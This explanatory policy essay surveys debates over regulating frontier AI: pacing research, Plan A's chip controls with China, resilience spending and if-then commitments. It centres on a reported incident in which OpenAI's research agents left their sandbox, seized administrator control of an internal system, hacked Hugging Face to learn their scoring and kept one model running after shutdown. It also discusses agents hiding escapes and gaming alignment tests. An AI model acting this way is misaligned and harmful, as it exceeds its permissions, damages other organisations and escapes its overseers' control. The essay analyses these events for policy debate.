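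Many AI safety researchers see the incident as a failure of alignment, because nobody told the agents to break into another company, but they did so to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) summarises these researchers' worry that alignment will become harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and that incidents like this one will become more common and do more damage.

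The remedy that follows is to slow down. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. According to the blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the news about OpenAI's agents left many people in that debate far more alarmed. Cotra notes that by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

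Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents as mainly a security problem. They say OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that known methods of *AI control*, which limit what an agent can do even if it tries to get around them, would have prevented the attack. They don't think ordinary computer security is enough, because more capable agents will need better controls than anyone has yet. They would make companies liable for what their agents do, and would invest in research on control, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

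Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, put the blame more squarely on OpenAI's managers. They warn that investigators who start by asking why a model behaved as it did may end up building the company's defence for it. Their evidence is a 64-day timeline:

- On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but shut nothing down.
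- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, another alert revealed that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.
- Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July, and found a last one still running on 29 July.

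On this reading, regulators and prosecutors should treat the attack as an ordinary failure of safeguards and hold the company responsible, much as California's lawsuit tries to do.

Singh (2026) points out in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that the staff leading the July response didn't know about the message board their colleagues had found in June. This makes the timeline look less damning, but Singh still holds OpenAI responsible. He proposes a safety team that sees the findings of both researchers and security staff, can refuse to let a test restart, and must record its reasons. A duty to report incidents to the state would not by itself create such a team.

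All these readings could be partly right, but they lead to different predictions. If poor security was the main cause, escapes should become rare once companies adopt the controls they already know about. If alignment is getting harder, more capable agents will get around those controls or hide their actions better. A year without reported escapes would therefore reassure Kapoor and Narayanan, but a safety researcher might suspect that agents were still escaping undetected.

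Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents hid their traces badly and that the public learned about them while they were still far from causing serious harm. That is reasonable evidence about the agents of 2026, but it doesn't show whether more capable ones will be equally clumsy. Evaluators could learn more by having a model misbehave on purpose and counting how often a company's monitoring catches it. If the monitoring caught nearly every case, a year with no detected incidents at that company would be much stronger evidence that its agents were behaving well.

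### Choices that information does not make

Suppose a government had honest safety reports, prompt incident reports, well-protected whistleblowers and an excellent testing agency. It would still have to decide:

- Whether to allow open-weight releases. Tests can measure how much a model helps attackers and defenders today, but not whether the benefits justify a release that nobody can undo.
- Whether to require licences. When the evidence is incomplete, either the company has to prove that a model is safe or the state has to prove that it is dangerous, and no test can say which of them should carry that burden.
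- Whether to cap the use of AI in AI research. Good measurements might show how fast research is going, but legislators would have to decide how fast is too fast.
- Whether to halt development. This depends on how much medical and economic progress people are willing to give up to reduce a risk of unknown size.

The AI Futures Project has tried to make some of these choices concrete. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four ways for the US government to slow down its own companies:

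- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. For example, the government could make companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors would check the shares, and companies would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. That leaves 5% for everything else, including training better models.
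- A limit on which models may help with AI research, perhaps only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors. The example they give is less than a 1% existential risk per month.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit would be the best policy if a government carried it out well, but they admit that it depends on subjective judgement, which makes it vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Their example limit of 1% a month comes to a risk of about 11% over a year, because the chance of getting through 12 months safely is 0.99^12, or about 89%. Many people would want a far lower limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate such a risk at all.

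Of the four options, a pause requires the least information. Lifland and colleagues say that the government could slow companies down now with almost no preparation, though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. Without trained auditors and good measurements, an alarmed government could only order a pause. The shared policies don't settle whether to restrict AI, but they would make lighter restrictions possible. People with the product view have some reason to want that, even if they oppose all four options.

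Any limit on recursive self-improvement also needs a definition of the term. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica is openly sceptical of new regulation, but supporters of a ban would have to answer the same question. The nine-month rule avoids part of the problem because an auditor can check a model's age, but the auditor would still have to decide which work counts as AI research.

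### What Plan A would need

Plan A is the course of action that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, its July 2026 scenario. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains how the agreement could work even if each government expected the other to cheat. (The blogger Scott Alexander wrote small parts of the scenario.)

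The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then use sales records and the high power consumption of large data centres to find existing chips, 98.5% of which the project estimates they could locate. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed data centres that inspectors from the other country could audit.

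Companies would keep training models in these data centres, but only below a ceiling on capability that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries would hold the ceiling for some years at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment. They couldn't wait indefinitely, because the agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. Either country might use hidden chips to build something dangerous, though by the project's estimate this would take more than a decade. Training will also keep getting cheaper until a university laboratory could do it.

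Plan A also calls for "total research transparency". Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design. Anyone could also run any experiment that a researcher inside a company could run. Governments would look for dangerous research and negotiate bans on it.

The table compares the main parts of Plan A with what the shared policies could provide.

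| Part of Plan A | What the shared policies provide | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open research | Published safety plans and summaries of test results | Training code, model designs and access to experiments |
| Inspectors | Public testing institutes and, in Illinois, private auditors | A right to enter data centres, including foreign ones |
| A ceiling on capability | Ways to measure capability | An agreed limit and the power to enforce it |
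| Detecting cheats | Incident reports and whistleblowers | Cover for staff in every participating country |
| Control of chips | Nothing | A register of chips, control of sales and licensed data centres |
| A deal with China | Little beyond shared testing methods | The deal |

A government that wanted Plan A would get some useful experience from the shared policies, but it would have to build the plan's central part separately. A safety report describes what a company's models can do, but it doesn't cover where the company's chips are or how a rival government is using its own chips. Even a perfect disclosure law would not reassure an American president who suspected that China had a secret training project.

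Supporters and critics disagree about how soon the technology for checking such a deal could be ready. Alexander says one to two years. According to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project's own assessment is that core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that no technology for verifying how people use AI chips is mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world are working on it. Both views could be right if governments quickly spent a lot more, but the five shared policies don't include that spending.

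In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's writers put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at only 5% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. The writers argue for it because they think every alternative is worse.

### What resilience would need

People with the product view would also have to add a lot to the shared policies. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call for AI-assisted *red-teaming*, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. This would cover schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses as well as technology companies. They also want rewards for people who report security flaws, better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Many of these defences would help whether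 or not an attacker used AI.

The shared policies provide the warnings for such a programme, but not the money for repairs. A testing institute can tell hospitals what the newest models can do, and incident reports can show which attacks are spreading. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Britain's test network had a median cost of $168. At that price, one attempt on each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States would cost about $1 million. Real hospital networks are larger, so the true cost would be higher. If repairs cost an average of $500,000 per hospital, they would total $3 billion, or 300 times CAISI's yearly budget.

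Resilience also requires many people to act. Congress has to fund it, agencies have to share information, and thousands of local managers have to install the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is not known for doing this well. They blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure, which make it tempting for a president to act alone against a few AI companies.

Still, the shared policies are closer to a resilience programme than to Plan A. To act on a warning, for example, a hospital mainly needs more money and staff, not a treaty or a new legal power.

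### The case that the shared policies postpone the dispute

People with the agent view have several reasons to fear that the shared policies will only delay a decision.

People interpret new evidence through what they already believe. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter argued that more published research would not change the minds of people who had considered the danger and still dismissed it, and wanted a ban on new models. Narayanan and Kapoor do not draw that conclusion, but they write in AI as Normal Technology that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

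More reports can even widen a disagreement. Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that the agent view is right. The first believes that escapes by AI agents are four times as likely if that view is right. The second believes that careless companies would have just as many escapes either way. After both read reports of three separate escapes, the first should be over 98% sure of the agent view and the second should still be at 50%, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

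Evidence has changed some minds, though, so the commenter was too pessimistic. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in September that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. The groups still recommend different remedies, but each has admitted errors that matter to its argument.

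Even if compulsory audits work very well, they could also begin after the event that most concerns people who see AI as an agent. The AI Futures Project now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and Illinois's first compulsory audits begin in January 2028. This timetable is not a problem for someone who expects such AI in 2045.

Modest laws may also make people less interested in stronger ones. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported experiments on support for a carbon tax. Support fell when they also offered people a small measure making green energy the default choice for households. Telling participants how little the default would achieve removed the effect. Nobody has shown that AI disclosure laws work the same way, and California has moved towards stronger rules since passing one. But the experiments suggest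 that politicians who support the shared policies should be honest about how much those policies leave undone.

Alexander objects more broadly to plans that only "regulate a little more" or react to events as they come. He argues that governments can't react well unless they know what outcome they want. The AI Futures Project tests its own proposals by writing out, step by step, how each could succeed. Supporters of the shared policies could do the same by describing who would act on a bad audit in 2029, what legal power they would use, and how the company would respond.

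### The case that government powers would keep growing

Kapoor and Narayanan's May essay raises the opposite worry, that once governments start restricting AI they won't know where to stop. Controls on nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and inspections, and at times military confrontation, even though the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, so governments that insisted on keeping dangerous abilities scarce would have to keep adding controls, eventually over customers' access to closed models and over where researchers may work.

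In the history that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, governments sometimes give up powers over a technology, but not always. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but reversed most of this after court rulings and policy changes. But the FBI kept the surveillance powers it gained after terrorists began using dynamite.

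In 15 months, California went from a disclosure law to proposed limits on research. The shift also fits this worry, although the attacks by AI agents explain much of it.

Plan A accepts an important part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. It says the deal with China should achieve its purpose within a few decades, partly because cheaper training would gradually make the deal unenforceable. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then after five years a government that wanted to keep that ability scarce would have to regulate training runs 243 times smaller than at the start. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments shouldn't rely on such controls, while the AI Futures Project concludes that governments should use the time the controls provide.

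How intrusive the controls would be depends partly on which computers they cover. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that regulators could leave ordinary computers alone. The largest successful training run on scattered machines so far reached only about 0.1% of a frontier model's scale, and it still used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which would be hard to hide. This argument is good for now, but it will get weaker as training gets cheaper.

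Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who wants extraordinary powers to say where those powers would end. Plan A answers that its strictest controls become less necessary around 2040, after governments have given aligned AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons. That may not reassure someone who worries about the growth of government power.

### Building capacity while the argument continues

Winter and Bullock advise people who want strict rules to back the shared policies now, because capacity takes years to build, and to keep campaigning for more. They tell those who fear excessive regulation that an unprepared government is more likely to regulate harshly and badly when it becomes alarmed. They also warn that regulations are hard to change. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, but the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete.

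The April advice to keep campaigning looks better now than it did then, because Californian legislators have since introduced a bill for a moratorium on self-improving AI. The bill may never pass, but the existing disclosure law clearly didn't stop legislators from proposing it.

The reply to people who fear growing government power is less convincing. Skilled officials may write better rules, but they also make strict rules easier to carry out. Fist and colleagues try to address this by recommending only measures that avoid creating a regulator likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. The test is sensible, but officials would have to reapply it each time they gained a new power.

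*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes", so that people can slow AI down if they get stronger evidence that they need to. People can support having brakes without agreeing on when to use them. But the five shared policies would mostly help people monitor AI and notice danger. The brakes would be legal powers to stop a release or limit a training run, and the two sides have not agreed on those.

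### Agreement without federal action

The case for starting with the shared policies assumes that governments will adopt what both sides support. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on agreed measures such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. In September, VandeHei's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) accused the White House, Congress and the leading AI companies of making "no serious effort" to control AI.

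There has been some activity since May. The president's June order on testing relies on companies to volunteer, but two bills would create legal duties:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers would have to report one that, without prompting, showed that it could greatly speed up AI research.
- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

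Neither had become law by early December. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Creating one would go further than any of the shared policies, but it too remains a proposal.

Policies with broad support may still not become law, partly because Congress passes few laws of any kind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds broad agreement on frontier AI rules but continuing disputes over definitions and scope, which have often held up legislation.

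A third obstacle is the dispute that the shared policies were meant to postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft Great American AI Act combines transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Institute for Law & AI opposes the draft as written, but says a similar bill with narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

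People who think the shared policies are roughly enough can accept a three-year ban on going further, but people who expect dangerous AI in 2027 can't, because the ban would cover the years they care about most. Legislators who agree on every reporting duty in the bill can still vote differently because they disagree about what should come next.

### Deciding the response in advance

Both sides could make progress by agreeing now on what evidence would justify stronger action later. An *if-then commitment* specifies an observable condition and the response to it. For example, a company might promise that if a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, it will not release the model until particular safeguards are in place.

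Fist and colleagues want CAISI to write guidelines that include their proposed thresholds for automated research and cover how to keep a company commercially viable. But if a company crossed a threshold, the government would only have to consider moving resources to safer work, not promise to do so. The two sides could agree on a threshold and postpone their argument until a company crossed it.

A firmer commitment would need a reliable measurement, and Cotra doubts that anyone has one for loss of control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* asks how anyone would know that the condition for stopping had been met. It also asks what would happen if companies kept buying chips during a slowdown, since they might then advance very quickly once it ended.

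Even with a good measurement, people can disagree about the burden of proof. Suppose a law requires action when a company's progress speeds up by a factor of 2, and future estimates are proportionally as uncertain as METR's for Anthropic (1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8). If officials must act as soon as they can't rule out a factor of 2, they would act at a central estimate of about 1.4. If they must wait until the whole range is above 2, they would act at about 2.5. People who agree on the threshold could therefore still disagree about when officials must act, with those who hold the agent view tending to prefer the earlier date and those who hold the product view the later one.

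Companies also have a reason to influence the result. A company that would lose computing power at a factor of 2 might choose the measure that gives the lowest estimate or hide some of the work from evaluators. Independent measurement and whistleblower protection would make this harder, so the shared policies could help support a stronger rule.

A trigger based on events would avoid some of these problems. For example, a law could require companies to adopt the control methods that experts already consider effective, and to have independent testers confirm that they work. If an agent still escaped and attacked another organisation, the company would have to stop using models of that capability for automated research until it showed that better controls worked. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that control can keep up with capability given enough investment, so such an escape would count against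 their position. Many safety researchers would see it as the failure they had predicted.

Agreeing on even this rule would be hard. Somebody would have to decide whether an escape was too small to matter, or whether the testers had made a mistake. People with the agent view may also refuse to wait for another escape, since a more capable agent could do irreversible harm the first time. People with the product view may want an equally firm promise to end the extra restrictions, for example after three years without a serious failure. Safety researchers would object that an agent able to hide its escapes could also go three years without a detected failure.
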